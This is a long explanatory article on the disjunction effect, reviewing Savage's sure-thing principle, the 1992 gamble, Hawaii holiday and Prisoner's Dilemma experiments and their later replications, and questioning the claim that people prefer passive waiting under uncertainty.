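# Uncertainty aversion and the preference for waiting over acting when an outcome is unknown

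## What does it mean to prefer waiting to acting when an outcome is unknown?

People sometimes turn down an option while an outcome is unknown, even though they would take it whatever the outcome was. For example, a student has just taken a hard exam and will get the result the day after tomorrow. She can buy a cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii, but the offer ends tomorrow. She would book it as a reward if she knew she had passed, or to recover before the resit if she knew she had failed. Because she doesn't know the result, she doesn't book it.

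Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, named this pattern the disjunction effect because the student faces a disjunction (she either passed or failed). Some later theorists have concluded from it, much more broadly, that people generally prefer waiting to acting under uncertainty. To judge that conclusion, we need to know which rule the student breaks and what she is actually doing when she doesn't book.

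### The sure-thing principle

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the rule in 1954, in a passage that an anthology later reprinted as Savage (1988), *The sure-thing principle*. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property, and he believes the next presidential election matters to whether it is a good buy. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he should buy now without knowing who will win. In general, if you would prefer an option knowing that an event will happen, and also knowing that it won't, you should prefer it when you don't know which. The rule also applies if you prefer the option in one case and are indifferent in the other, so long as you don't think the case in which you prefer it is virtually impossible. Savage admitted that real decisions rarely come in such a convenient form, but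 he thought that hardly any other principle of choice "finds such ready acceptance".

The rule follows from expected utility, the standard measure of an option's worth under uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Here *p* is the chance that the Republican wins, and *U* is how much the businessman values an option under a given winner.

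Buying: *p* × U(buy, Republican) + (1 − *p*) × U(buy, Democrat)

Not buying: *p* × U(not buy, Republican) + (1 − *p*) × U(not buy, Democrat)

Difference: *p* × [U(buy, Rep.) − U(not buy, Rep.)] + (1 − *p*) × [U(buy, Dem.) − U(not buy, Dem.)]

Both brackets are positive because he would buy no matter who wins. The difference is therefore positive for any *p*, so he doesn't need an opinion about the odds.

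But *p* has to be the same in the first two lines. The computer scientist Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, illustrates this with a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. To use invented numbers, suppose buying is worth 10 to him under a Republican mayor and 2 under a Democrat, while not buying is worth 8 and 0. Buying is better by 2 under either mayor. But if the purchase raises the Democrat's chances from 20% to 80%, buying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and not buying is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so he should wait until the votes are in and then buy.

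So the rule applies only if the act doesn't change the probability of the event. Jeffrey wanted to limit it further, to cases where acts and events are completely independent. Pearl thinks this excludes too much, since a correlation alone does no harm. If women seek a treatment more often than men, for example, the rule still applies, because the treatment doesn't change anyone's sex. The student's case meets the condition because she has already handed in her paper, and booking a flight won't change the mark.

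The literature is somewhat confused about what "the sure-thing principle" refers to. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage never made the businessman's rule a formal axiom. The rule relied on notions such as "knowing" that his system did not define, so he kept it as a loose principle to motivate axioms that he could state exactly. Most decision theorists now use the name for one of those axioms, P2. Under P2, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that shared payment should make no difference to the choice between them. Esponda and Vespa (2023) point out in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* that P2 is the businessman's rule with an extra restriction on preferences. Someone can therefore violate P2 while reasoning case by case as the businessman does, whereas the student violates the businessman's rule itself.

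So far this concerns one person's preferences. Experimenters mostly see the choices of groups, some in known conditions, where participants learn how the event turned out, and others in an unknown condition, where they do not. To compare these, researchers use the law of total probability, by which an overall probability is the weighted average of the probabilities under each possible case. Suppose 60% of students would book after a pass, 50% would book after a fail, and half of them pass. Then the share who book without knowing should be

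0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55.

Whatever the pass rate, the answer has to lie between 50% and 60%. If only 30% book, not knowing has changed what people do.

Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, derive the sure-thing principle from this law. They interpret "people prefer A to B" as "people are more likely to choose A than B", and conclude that anyone who violates the principle also violates classical probability. Pearl argues that the principle can't be derived from probability theory alone, because the theory describes events and has no concept of an act. I don't think the two positions conflict, since Yukalov and Sornette's concerns how many people choose an option and Pearl's concerns how much an option is worth to the person choosing.

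If 60% of students want the holiday after a pass and 50% want it after a fail, as few as 10 in 100 might want it in both cases, while 50 want it only after a pass and 40 only after a fail. The sure-thing principle does not apply to those 90, and any of them could sensibly decline to book while the result is unknown. A low share of bookings in the unknown condition is therefore not enough to show that anybody violated the principle. Showing that requires the same person's answers in every condition.

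### Risk, ambiguity and the timing of the event

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, from ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg made the distinction famous in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, where he observed that many people would rather bet on an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion or uncertainty aversion.

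"Uncertainty aversion" has a different sense in quantum decision theory, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics to model human choice, usually without supposing that the brain is a quantum object. In *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how machines might imitate emotional human decisions, the physicist Yukalov (2023) moves within a paragraph from the preference for known over unknown risks to people too frightened to act, like a rabbit that freezes in front of a boa. Yukalov and Sornette also present the reluctance to act as a consequence of the preference for known risks. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*, likewise use "uncertainty aversion" for both the disjunction effect and Ellsberg's urns.

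Ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for preferring known probabilities to unknown ones, does not imply a preference for waiting. A person who bets on an urn with a known mix of balls instead of one with an unknown mix is still acting, because she has chosen between two bets and had no option to wait. Conversely, someone may refuse to gamble while the result of an earlier fair coin toss is hidden, even though every probability in the problem is known. It is clearer to keep "ambiguity aversion" for the preference for known probabilities and to call the preference for waiting a reluctance to act under uncertainty.

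It also matters whether the event has already happened. The student's exam is over and her result is fixed, so she lacks only knowledge of it, while the businessman's election hasn't happened yet. Savage meant his rule to cover both cases, but there can be more good reasons to wait when the event is in the future, because an act might still influence it, as in Jeffrey's mayoral race, and other useful news may arrive in the meantime.

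Yukalov and Sornette give the 1988 American presidential election as an example in which the unknown outcome is still in the future. Investors expected shares to fall whoever won, so they had reason to sell beforehand, yet many waited until after the vote and sold at lower prices. The example is suggestive at best, because it rests on the opinions of market analysts, and we can't tell from prices whether the investors who waited would have sold under either winner.

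Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) add in *Reason-based choice* that the student will know whether she passed long before the holiday begins, so the uncertainty affects her only when she has to decide.

### Declining, deferring and keeping the status quo

When the student doesn't book, she may be declining, or refusing the offer for good. She may be deferring, or postponing the choice while keeping the offer open, sometimes for a fee. Or she may be keeping the status quo, the situation she ends up in if she does nothing. In her case, doing nothing amounts to declining because the offer lapses tomorrow. If a friend had already booked a place for her, doing nothing would mean going to Hawaii, and she would have to cancel to stay home.

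Anderson (2003), in *The psychology of doing nothing*, reviews four such habits: putting a choice off, sticking with the status quo, preferring omissions to actions, and "inaction inertia", which is passing up a decent offer after recently missing a better one. The causes can differ from one habit to the next. Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, gave 312 people eight everyday student dilemmas and let them choose an option, defer the choice or refuse every option. The researchers varied the time pressure, the amount of information and the attractiveness of the options. Deferral depended mainly on time pressure, on how hard people found the choice and on how indecisive they were by temperament. Refusal depended only on the situation, mainly on how attractive the options were. These were hypothetical choices in an online survey, but the results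 are a reason to treat refusal and deferral as different responses. Berens and Funke note that earlier consumer studies often did not separate the two.

The same lumping affects the holiday problem. Tversky and Shafir's participants could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to hold the price until the result came out. Shafir and colleagues report that 61% of those who didn't know their result paid the $5, and only 7% turned the holiday down. Yukalov and Sornette add the two figures and enter 0.68 as the probability of not buying. Yukalov likewise writes that most students "forgo vacations", although most of them had paid to keep the holiday available.

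Paying a fee is also an active choice, unlike freezing, because a truly passive student would have let the offer lapse. The fee is odd because a student who would book either way gets no instrumental information from it, meaning information that could change which option is best for her. The gambling question that Tversky and Shafir also used had no third option of paying to wait. Participants could only accept or reject a bet, so refusing it was a decision to keep the status quo.

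### The general claim

Yukalov states the general point most strongly, writing that decisions that require activity under uncertainty are "less attractive than passive waiting". His theory represents this with a number, the attraction factor, which lowers the predicted probability of acting. He means the claim to describe the typical person, averaged over large groups, so a few bold or timid individuals can't show whether it is true.

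The claim is true only if the disjunction effect is real. People must regularly refuse an option when the outcome is unknown, even though those same people would accept it if they knew the outcome, whatever it was. They must also do this in more than one scenario.

Uncertainty aversion also requires that the uncertainty itself puts people off acting. Tversky and Shafir, who named the effect, instead suggested that people are reluctant to think through what each outcome would imply. Their participants followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of their preferences under each outcome. Shafir and colleagues describe a version of the gambling question in which the first bet had left the player well ahead whichever way it went. Not knowing the result did not put people off the second bet in that case. However, *¿La incertidumbre causa inercia en la toma de decisiones?* ("Does uncertainty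 cause inertia in decision-making?") attributes people's attachment to a status quo gamble in its experiment equally to a dislike of regret and to indecision in the face of ambiguity.

Finally, not knowing must make people more passive, not just change their choice. Esponda and Vespa gave 1,164 participants five classic problems, including Ellsberg-style bets, an auction and a committee vote. Each problem came in its usual form and in a form that asked people to choose as if the event in which their choice mattered had occurred. Between 20% and 70% of participants, depending on the problem, broke the sure-thing principle. But participants were choosing between bets, bids or votes, so breaking the principle need not involve waiting. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other, raises the same difficulty. Shafir and colleagues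 report that players cooperated more often when they did not know the other's move than when they knew it, whichever move it was. Cooperating is no more passive than betraying, and Yukalov attributes the result to the appeal of cooperation, so he needs a second emotion to explain it.

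## What did the original experiments find?

The 1992 evidence comes from a bet, a holiday problem and a game against another player. In each, the share of people who chose a given option without knowing the outcome fell outside the range of shares among people who knew it. Only the bet is a simple choice between acting and not acting, because the holiday problem has two ways of not buying and the game has no passive move.

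### The two-step gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just bet on the toss of a fair coin, winning $200 or losing $100. The coin had already landed, and the students could now play an identical game or refuse. In one version they knew they had won the first bet, in another they knew they had lost it, and in a third they would find out only after deciding about the second bet.

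Every student answered all three versions. Shafir and colleagues report that the win version came first, the loss version a week later and the unknown version ten days after that. The researchers told students to treat each decision separately, and hid each version among similar problems so that students wouldn't notice the connection. Noticing it would have made them more likely to follow the sure-thing principle.

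| Result of the first bet | Played again | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 69% | 31% |
| Lost $100 | 59% | 41% |
| Not known | 36% | 64% |

The first bet was a fair coin toss, so by the law of total probability, the share of people who played again without knowing the result should have been the average of the shares who did so after a known win (0.69) and a known loss (0.59). That average is 0.64, but the observed share was 0.36.

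The second bet is worth $50 on average (0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100). A student who doesn't know the first result can still work out where each answer would leave her over the two bets:

- If she refuses, she has an equal chance of being $200 up or $100 down.
- If she plays, she has a 25% chance of being $400 up, a 50% chance of being $100 up and a 25% chance of being $200 down.

Playing again doubles her average winnings from $50 to $100 and halves her chance of finishing behind, but if she finishes behind, she loses twice as much. Someone who dreads losing $200 could sensibly refuse. But she can end up $200 down only if she lost the first bet, so she should also refuse when she knows she lost it. Many students refused when they didn't know the result of the first bet but accepted when they knew they had lost it.

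About 40% of the students played again both after a win and after a loss. Under the sure-thing principle, all of these students should have played in the unknown version too, but 65% of them refused. This was the most common set of answers, given by 27% of all the students.

The 27% of students who played after a win and after a loss, but refused when the outcome was unknown, are weaker evidence about individuals than they look. If each student's three answers were independent, the expected share with this pattern would be 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 = 0.26, close to the observed 27%. So we can't tell from this figure whether these students had a settled habit of breaking the principle or wavered and decided afresh each time. Wavering doesn't explain the main result, though, because it gives no reason for the share playing to fall from about 64% when the outcome was known to 36% when it was unknown.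 Shafir and colleagues also reject unreliable answers as an explanation.

The fixed order may also have affected the results. The unknown version always came last, 17 days after the win version, and students may have lost interest in gambling by then. But when the researchers gave each version to a separate group of people, the percentages were essentially the same as when the same students answered every version. The money was imaginary in every case. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), who later repeated the gamble and holiday studies, describe both as hypothetical decisions.

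Refusing the second bet is the passive answer, because it keeps the status quo and the student has no way to defer. It is also the cautious answer, because playing adds a possible loss of $200. We therefore can't tell from this gamble whether a student who refuses is reluctant to act or reluctant to take on more risk. To separate the two, researchers would need a version in which the second bet went ahead unless the student cancelled it.

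In the version that left the player ahead whatever happened, the researchers added $400 to both results of the first bet, so the player had won either $600 or $300. The second bet was the same as before, with an even chance to win $200 or lose $100. They divided 171 people equally into three groups. Of those who knew they had won $300, 69% played again, as did 75% of those who knew they had won $600 and 73% of those who didn't know which they had won.

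This is a serious problem for the view that uncertainty in itself makes acting less attractive. The second bet and the passive answer were the same, and the first result was just as uncertain, yet people were as willing to play as when they knew it. With only 57 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but it would almost certainly have shown a drop as large as the one in the original gamble. Unlike in that gamble, nobody could finish behind, because even the worst case left the player $200 up. Shafir and colleagues conclude that people need a definite reason to play. In the original gamble, people who have won can play again without ending up behind, and people who have lost can try to get their money back, but people who don't know the result don't know which reason applies.

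### The Hawaii holiday

In the holiday problem, the researchers asked people to imagine being a student who is tired at the end of the autumn term and waiting for an exam result. If they had failed, they would have to resit the exam a couple of months later. The holiday was a five-day trip to Hawaii.

Sixty-six students read the version in which the result was unknown. Two other groups, of 67 students each, read the same story, except that one group was told they had passed and the other that they had failed. Every group chose from the same three answers.

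| Exam result | Buy the holiday | Don't buy it | Pay $5 to keep the offer open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Later writers often quote only the share who bought. For example, Aerts and D'Hooghe (2008), in *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought*, reprint the whole problem but give only the figures of 54%, 57% and 32%, and describe people as refusing the holiday when they don't know the result. That description is hard to defend, because about nine in ten of the 68% who didn't buy in the unknown condition paid to keep the offer open. Roughly 21 students bought the holiday, 40 paid the fee and only five turned it down.

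Fewer students refused the holiday outright when they didn't know their result than when they did. In the unknown condition, 93% either bought the holiday or paid the fee to keep the option open, compared with 84% of those who had passed and 88% of those who had failed. The groups are too small for us to make much of these differences, which come down to a few students, but there is no sign that uncertainty led people to give up the holiday.

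Only letting the offer lapse required no action, but paying the fee also avoided committing. "Passive waiting" could therefore mean doing nothing, which was slightly less common under uncertainty, or postponing the decision, which was twice as common, at 61% compared with 30% and 31% when the outcome was known. A theory that predicts only a fall in buying doesn't predict which of these people will do instead.

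About three in ten students paid the fee to postpone even when they already knew their exam result, perhaps because they wanted time to check their savings or ask a friend along. Not knowing the result raised that share by about 30 percentage points.

The wording may also have contributed. In the version where the exam result was unknown, the researchers described the fee as letting students buy the holiday "after you find out whether or not you passed the exam". Students who already knew their result read only that they could buy it at the same price the day after tomorrow. The longer wording pointed to a benefit of waiting, and may have led some students to treat the result as relevant even though it would not have changed their decision.

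It's also unclear how many students broke the sure-thing principle, because each saw only one version. Some may have wanted the holiday only if they had passed, or only if they had failed, and they would be right to pay $5 to learn their result first. To estimate how common such students were, Shafir and colleagues gave both the pass and fail versions to another 123 people. Two thirds made the same choice in both. The researchers argue that the other third, whose choice depended on the result, is too small a group to account for the 61% who paid to wait.

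The argument is fair, but the same figures make the apparent violation much smaller. If a third of students would buy after one result but not the other, adding the two buying rates, 54% and 57%, counts those students once and counts students who would buy either way twice. The share who would buy either way is therefore about (54 + 57 − 33) ÷ 2 = 39%. Under the sure-thing principle, at least that share should have bought without knowing the result, but 32% did. In a group of 66, the shortfall is about five students.

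This estimate is crude, because the 123 people were asked only whether they would buy, and adding the $5 option might have changed how many of them gave the same answer twice. Still, it shows how much the result depends on students who had a good reason to wait. Some of the drop from over half to under a third may be sensible behaviour.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners who can't communicate. Prosecutors offer each of them a deal for testifying against the other. A prisoner who stays silent cooperates with the other one, and a prisoner who testifies defects. Experimenters usually drop the story and give players a table of payoffs. *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) reproduces an example from the 1992 experiment, in points:

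| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 75 | You get 25 |
| **You defect** | You get 85 | You get 30 |

If her opponent cooperates, a player gets 10 points more by defecting than by cooperating, and if her opponent defects, she gets 5 points more. So for someone who cares only about her own points, defecting is better whatever the opponent does, as Pothos, Perry and colleagues (2011) explain in *Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*. The dilemma is that if both players reason this way, they get 30 points each instead of the 75 each they would get by cooperating.

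By the sure-thing principle, someone who would defect against either known move should also defect against an unknown one.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested this with 80 people who played on a computer for real payoffs, unlike the students in the gamble and holiday problems. Each person played a series of single games, each against a different unknown opponent. According to Yukalov, the researchers presented these opponents as other participants picked at random. Players received no feedback between games, so they could not learn how others behaved or build a reputation.

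In some of the games, the player knew the opponent's move before choosing. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, a paper on modelling such choices with quantum probability, the researchers explained this by telling players that a random draw had put them in a bonus group that received information about the opponent's strategy.

Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. If players thought both moves equally likely, we would expect a cooperation rate of 9.5% when they didn't know, halfway between 3% and 16%. Even if every player had been sure of facing a cooperator, the rate should have been no higher than 16%. Other accounts, such as Nasu and Maruyama's *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026), give the same results as defection rates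 of 97%, 84% and 63%.

The discrepancy was similar in size in the three experiments. Cooperation when the opponent's choice was unknown was 21 percentage points above the higher of the two rates when it was known. When the outcome was unknown, acceptance of the gamble was 23 points below the lower of its two known-outcome rates, and buying in the holiday problem was 22 points below the lower of its two. Pothos and colleagues later found a much weaker effect in their own version of the game.

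These percentages are shares of games, not people, since each person played several. A 37% cooperation rate could mean that some people always cooperated with unknown opponents, or that many did so occasionally. But Shafir and Tversky report that many individuals competed against both kinds of known opponent and cooperated with an unknown one, which violates the sure-thing principle.

The game has no passive option. A player has to choose one of two moves and has no earlier position to keep. The participants were choosing between two rows of a table of points, so their cooperation wasn't another case of people holding back, even though the prisoner in the original story cooperates by staying silent.

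Defecting was the safer choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who defects is sure of at least 30 points, while a player who cooperates may end up with 25, the lowest score in the table. Uncertainty therefore made people more likely to avoid a possible loss in the gamble but more likely to risk the worst score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A general reluctance to act can't explain both results, because players in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't have the option of doing nothing.

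Shafir and Tversky also let players pay to see the opponent's move before choosing their own, according to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), which uses the 1992 tasks to compare the answers of AI language models with those of people. Like someone who pays the $5 fee in the holiday problem, a player who pays puts off her choice until she knows more. If she would defect against either move, the information wouldn't change her choice.

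## Have the results held up?

The holiday result has held up better than the gamble result. Researchers who repeated the two-step gamble mostly found a smaller drop than in 1992, or no drop at all, in willingness to play again when the first result was unknown. In the largest replication, many people played more often when they didn't know the first result. Researchers have replicated the Prisoner's Dilemma result several times, usually with a much smaller effect.

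### Repeating the gamble

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) ran the gamble in four experiments for *The Disjunction Effect*, with the amounts in Austrian schillings. The first gave each version to a separate group at stakes equivalent to the original $200 and $100, and the second did the same with smaller stakes. In the third, 35 people answered all three versions side by side. The fourth used real money. According to *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020), the researchers led students to risk their own money and cancelled the debts at the end.

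None of the four experiments produced a significant disjunction effect, and people behaved the same way with real money as with imaginary money. That removes one worry about the 1992 gamble, in which the students only imagined their winnings. However, students willing to risk their own money probably like gambling more than most.

*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) gives the published rates for Kühberger's team as 72% playing again after a win, 47% after a loss and 48% when the result was unknown. These are probably averages over experiments, because the paper's figures for the original study are averages of its two 1992 versions. The 48% is well below the average of the rates after a win and after a loss, but it needn't reflect any dislike of uncertainty, since some people may have wanted to play only after a win.

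Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), in *The disjunction effect reexamined*, came closer to the original. They also gave 55 people all three versions side by side, in random order. About 64% played after a win, 47% after a loss and 38% when they didn't know the outcome. Moreira and Wichert give slightly different rates for this paper (63%, 45% and 41%), but in both sets of figures people played least often when they didn't know. The margin is small, with 26 people playing after a loss and 21 when they didn't know.

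In *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017), Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy examined whether the effect depends on culture. They recruited 101 engineering students in Bengaluru and tossed a real coin. Students who guessed the first toss correctly won 100 rupees, and those who guessed wrongly lost 50. The second bet doubled both amounts, whereas the two bets in the original study were identical. Seventy students learned the result of their first bet and 31 didn't.

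Of the winners, 76% played again, as did 58% of the losers and 55% of those who didn't know their result. The disjunction effect should be tested by comparing students who knew with students who didn't. That difference is about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 21, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with a drop as large as the one in the original study. The researchers instead see a disjunction effect because the 55% was not significantly above half, while the combined rate among students who knew was. But with only 31 students, almost any modest majority would fail to differ significantly from half.

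Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report a strong effect among women and none among men. Among the women, 41% played when they didn't know the outcome and 53% played after a loss. With 17 women in each group, that is a difference of two students.

Broekaert and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments. They paid American online workers a flat $0.90 to consider imaginary bets at five sizes, from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200, and excluded anyone who failed a hidden attention check. In their first experiment, 94 people saw all the versions in a random mix and showed no disjunction effect at any stake. Two further groups saw either only known results or only unknown ones. At the smallest stakes, 87% of people who didn't know the result played, against 68% of those who had won and 71% of those who had lost. This is the reverse of the 1992 pattern, but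 the difference was not significant after a correction for testing five stakes.

About half of the 822 participants in their second experiment answered the questions with known results first, and the rest started with the questions with unknown results. The table compares the rates at the original stakes with those from the other studies. The gap is the average of the two known rates minus the unknown rate, so a large positive number means that not knowing the result put people off.

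| Study | After a win | After a loss | Not known | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same 98 people | 69% | 59% | 36% | 28 |
| Tversky and Shafir, three groups of 71 | 69% | 57% | 38% | 25 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, average | 72% | 47% | 48% | 11.5 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, third experiment, 35 people | 80% | 37% | 43% | 15.5 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 55 people | 64% | 47% | 38% | 17.5 |
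| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 101 people in two groups | 76% | 58% | 55% | 12 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random mix, 94 people | 45% | 66% | 60% | −4.5 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first, 407 people | 60% | 73% | 67% | −0.5 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first, 415 people | 58% | 65% | 70% | −8.5 |

The order of the questions affected the results. People who answered the questions with unknown results first played more often when they didn't know the result of the first bet than when they knew they had won or knew they had lost. People who started with known results played neither more nor less often when they didn't know.

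Broekaert and colleagues then divided the sample by attitude to risk, using everyone's responses to ten single bets. Among the 393 people who accepted all ten, not knowing the outcome had little effect, whichever questions came first. The other 429 were more cautious. When the questions with known outcomes came first, this group played less if the outcome was unknown, though the drop was small and its significance depended on the version of the statistical test (*p* = .045 or .062). When the questions with unknown outcomes came first, the cautious group clearly played more if the outcome was unknown.

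This counts against the idea that uncertainty itself makes acting unattractive, because such a dislike should lower the rate of playing regardless of the order. The small drop among cautious people came in the order that Tversky and Shafir had used, but order can't fully explain the original result, because they also found the drop when they used separate groups.

### The 2021 replication

Ziano and colleagues repeated both the gamble and the holiday problem with 890 online participants, using materials very close to the originals. They used Cramer's V to measure how strongly people's answers depended on which version of a question they saw. It ranges from 0, when every version gets the same mix of answers, to 1, when the answers depend on the version as completely as possible.

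The calculation starts from the number of people who would have given each answer if the version made no difference. In the 1992 gamble with separate groups, about 54% of all 213 people played, so we would expect about 39 players in each group of 71. The actual numbers were roughly 49 after a win, 40 after a loss and 27 when the result was unknown. For every cell of the table, including the people who refused, we square the difference between the actual and expected number and divide by the expected number. The sum, called chi-squared, is about 14. Then

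V = √(chi-squared ÷ (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of versions or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. Here *k* is 2, so V = √(14 ÷ 213) ≈ 0.26.

For the gamble, Ziano and colleagues found a V of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.20. V can't be negative, so the lower limit means only that the data are compatible with no difference between the versions. The upper limit is below the original V of 0.26. A weak effect could still exist, but the researchers did not count the result as consistent with the original.

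The holiday result clearly replicated, with an effect size (V) of 0.30 (interval 0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32) in 1992. This makes it harder to blame the weak gamble result on careless online participants, who would have spoiled the holiday result too.

V increases with any difference between the versions, including the difference between winning and losing, and doesn't show the direction of the difference. If we treat the three sets of answers in Kühberger's third experiment as if they came from separate groups, V is about 0.38, higher than in the original gamble. Yet the share of people who played when the outcome was unknown (43%) lies between the shares who played after a loss (37%) and after a win (80%), and most of the V comes from people's eagerness to play after a win. A high V alone is therefore not evidence of a disjunction effect, and a replication also has to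 reproduce the pattern of answers. Ziano and colleagues describe their holiday results as consistent with the original ones.

The holiday effect, the one in which most people postponed, has held up. This supports the idea that people will pay to put off a decision until they know more. It gives much less support to the idea that they prefer to do nothing, which rested mainly on the gamble.

### Did any individual break the rule?

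The share of a group that chooses to play again can fall when the outcome is unknown, even if nobody breaks the sure-thing principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) give an extreme case in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. Half of a population would play again only after a win, the other half only after a loss, and nobody without knowing the outcome. The share playing again is then 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when the outcome is unknown, a bigger drop than in any of the experiments above.

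The reverse can also happen. Suppose half the people would play after either result but refuse when they don't know the result, while the other half would refuse after either result but play when they don't know. Everybody then breaks the principle, but the share who play is 50% in all three conditions.

Group figures can still catch some violations. If 90% of people would play after a win and 80% after a loss, at most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one of the two cases. At least 70% would therefore play in both, and by the sure-thing principle those people should also play when they don't know. In general,

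share playing when unknown ≥ share after a win + share after a loss − 100%.

The same reasoning, applied to refusals, shows that the share when the outcome is unknown can't exceed the sum of the shares for the two known outcomes. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call these two limits the disjunction law and prove that no stricter test is possible using group figures alone.

For the three separate groups tested in 1992, the floor is 69 + 57 − 100 = 26%, and 38% played, so those figures can't show that anyone broke the principle. The results are also above the floor in every other row of the gamble table and in the original holiday problem, where the floor for buying is 54 + 57 − 100 = 11% and 32% bought.

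So the gap in the table is only a convenient measure. The sure-thing principle doesn't require the rate when the outcome is unknown to be near the average of the rates when it is known. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that the law of total probability doesn't require this either, because telling people the result changes what they know and so creates a new set of probabilities.

Broekaert and colleagues list how often individuals gave each combination of answers, in their own experiments and three earlier ones, so readers can pick out the people to whom the principle applies. The middle column below covers those who played after a win and also after a loss. The last column also counts the few who refused in both cases but played when they didn't know the outcome.

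| Study | Played after either result | Of these, refused when unknown | Everyone whose answers broke the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 41% | 65% | 31% |
| Kühberger and colleagues, third experiment | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random mix | 28% | 18% | 11% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 45% | 18% | 11% |
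| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 39% | 17% | 14% |

Lambdin and Burdsal argued that only the people in the first column can test the principle, and that Kühberger's results might then be significant after all. Broekaert and colleagues disagree because they think each answer depends partly on chance, so one set of three answers doesn't reveal a person's settled view.

Broekaert and colleagues are right that some violations will be slips, but their table allows a rough check. People who generally want to play and sometimes slip should slip about as often in each version. In 1992, 27% of the students refused only when they didn't know the result, 11% only after a loss and 6% only after a win, which is far too uneven for random slips. Among Broekaert's participants who saw the known results first, 8% refused only when they didn't know, 8% only after a loss and 19% only after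 a win, so the unknown version did not put people off more than the others.

The 1992 answers are also odd because students who had accepted the bet after both known results were no more likely than the rest to play when the result was unknown (35% against 36%). In Broekaert's known-first group the figures were 82% and 55%, which is more like what we would expect from people with fairly stable tastes. The obvious difference is timing, as the 1992 students answered over 17 days, while Broekaert's participants finished in about ten minutes and could easily remember what they had just chosen.

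That suggests a defence of the original study. Questions asked close together may help people notice that they would play either way, and so hide the effect. Researchers often raise a related objection, that participants who are asked every question may work out what the experiment is for (Lambdin and Shaffer, 2009, *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*). But neither argument can explain the failures in which each person saw only one kind of question, as in Kühberger's first two experiments and part of Broekaert's first. Ziano and colleagues randomly assigned people to see one version or all of them, and got very similar results both ways.

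### Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma

Moreira and Wichert also collect replications of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Croson, by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg (*Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, 2010). Croson's figures don't belong in the comparison because, as Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out, her players guessed the other player's move instead of learning it. Players' guesses may depend on their own intended moves.

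The most recent replication is *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share of choices that were defections. The floor is the lowest defection rate consistent with the disjunction law when the opponent's move is unknown.

| Study | Opponent defected | Opponent cooperated | Not known | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
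| Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% | 59% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% | 50% |

In every row of the table, people defected least when they didn't know the other player's move. The gap between that rate and the lower of the two rates when the move was known is large only in the original study, at 21 percentage points, and in Busemeyer's, at 18. In the others it is five or six points, in line with the much weaker effect that Pothos and colleagues found.

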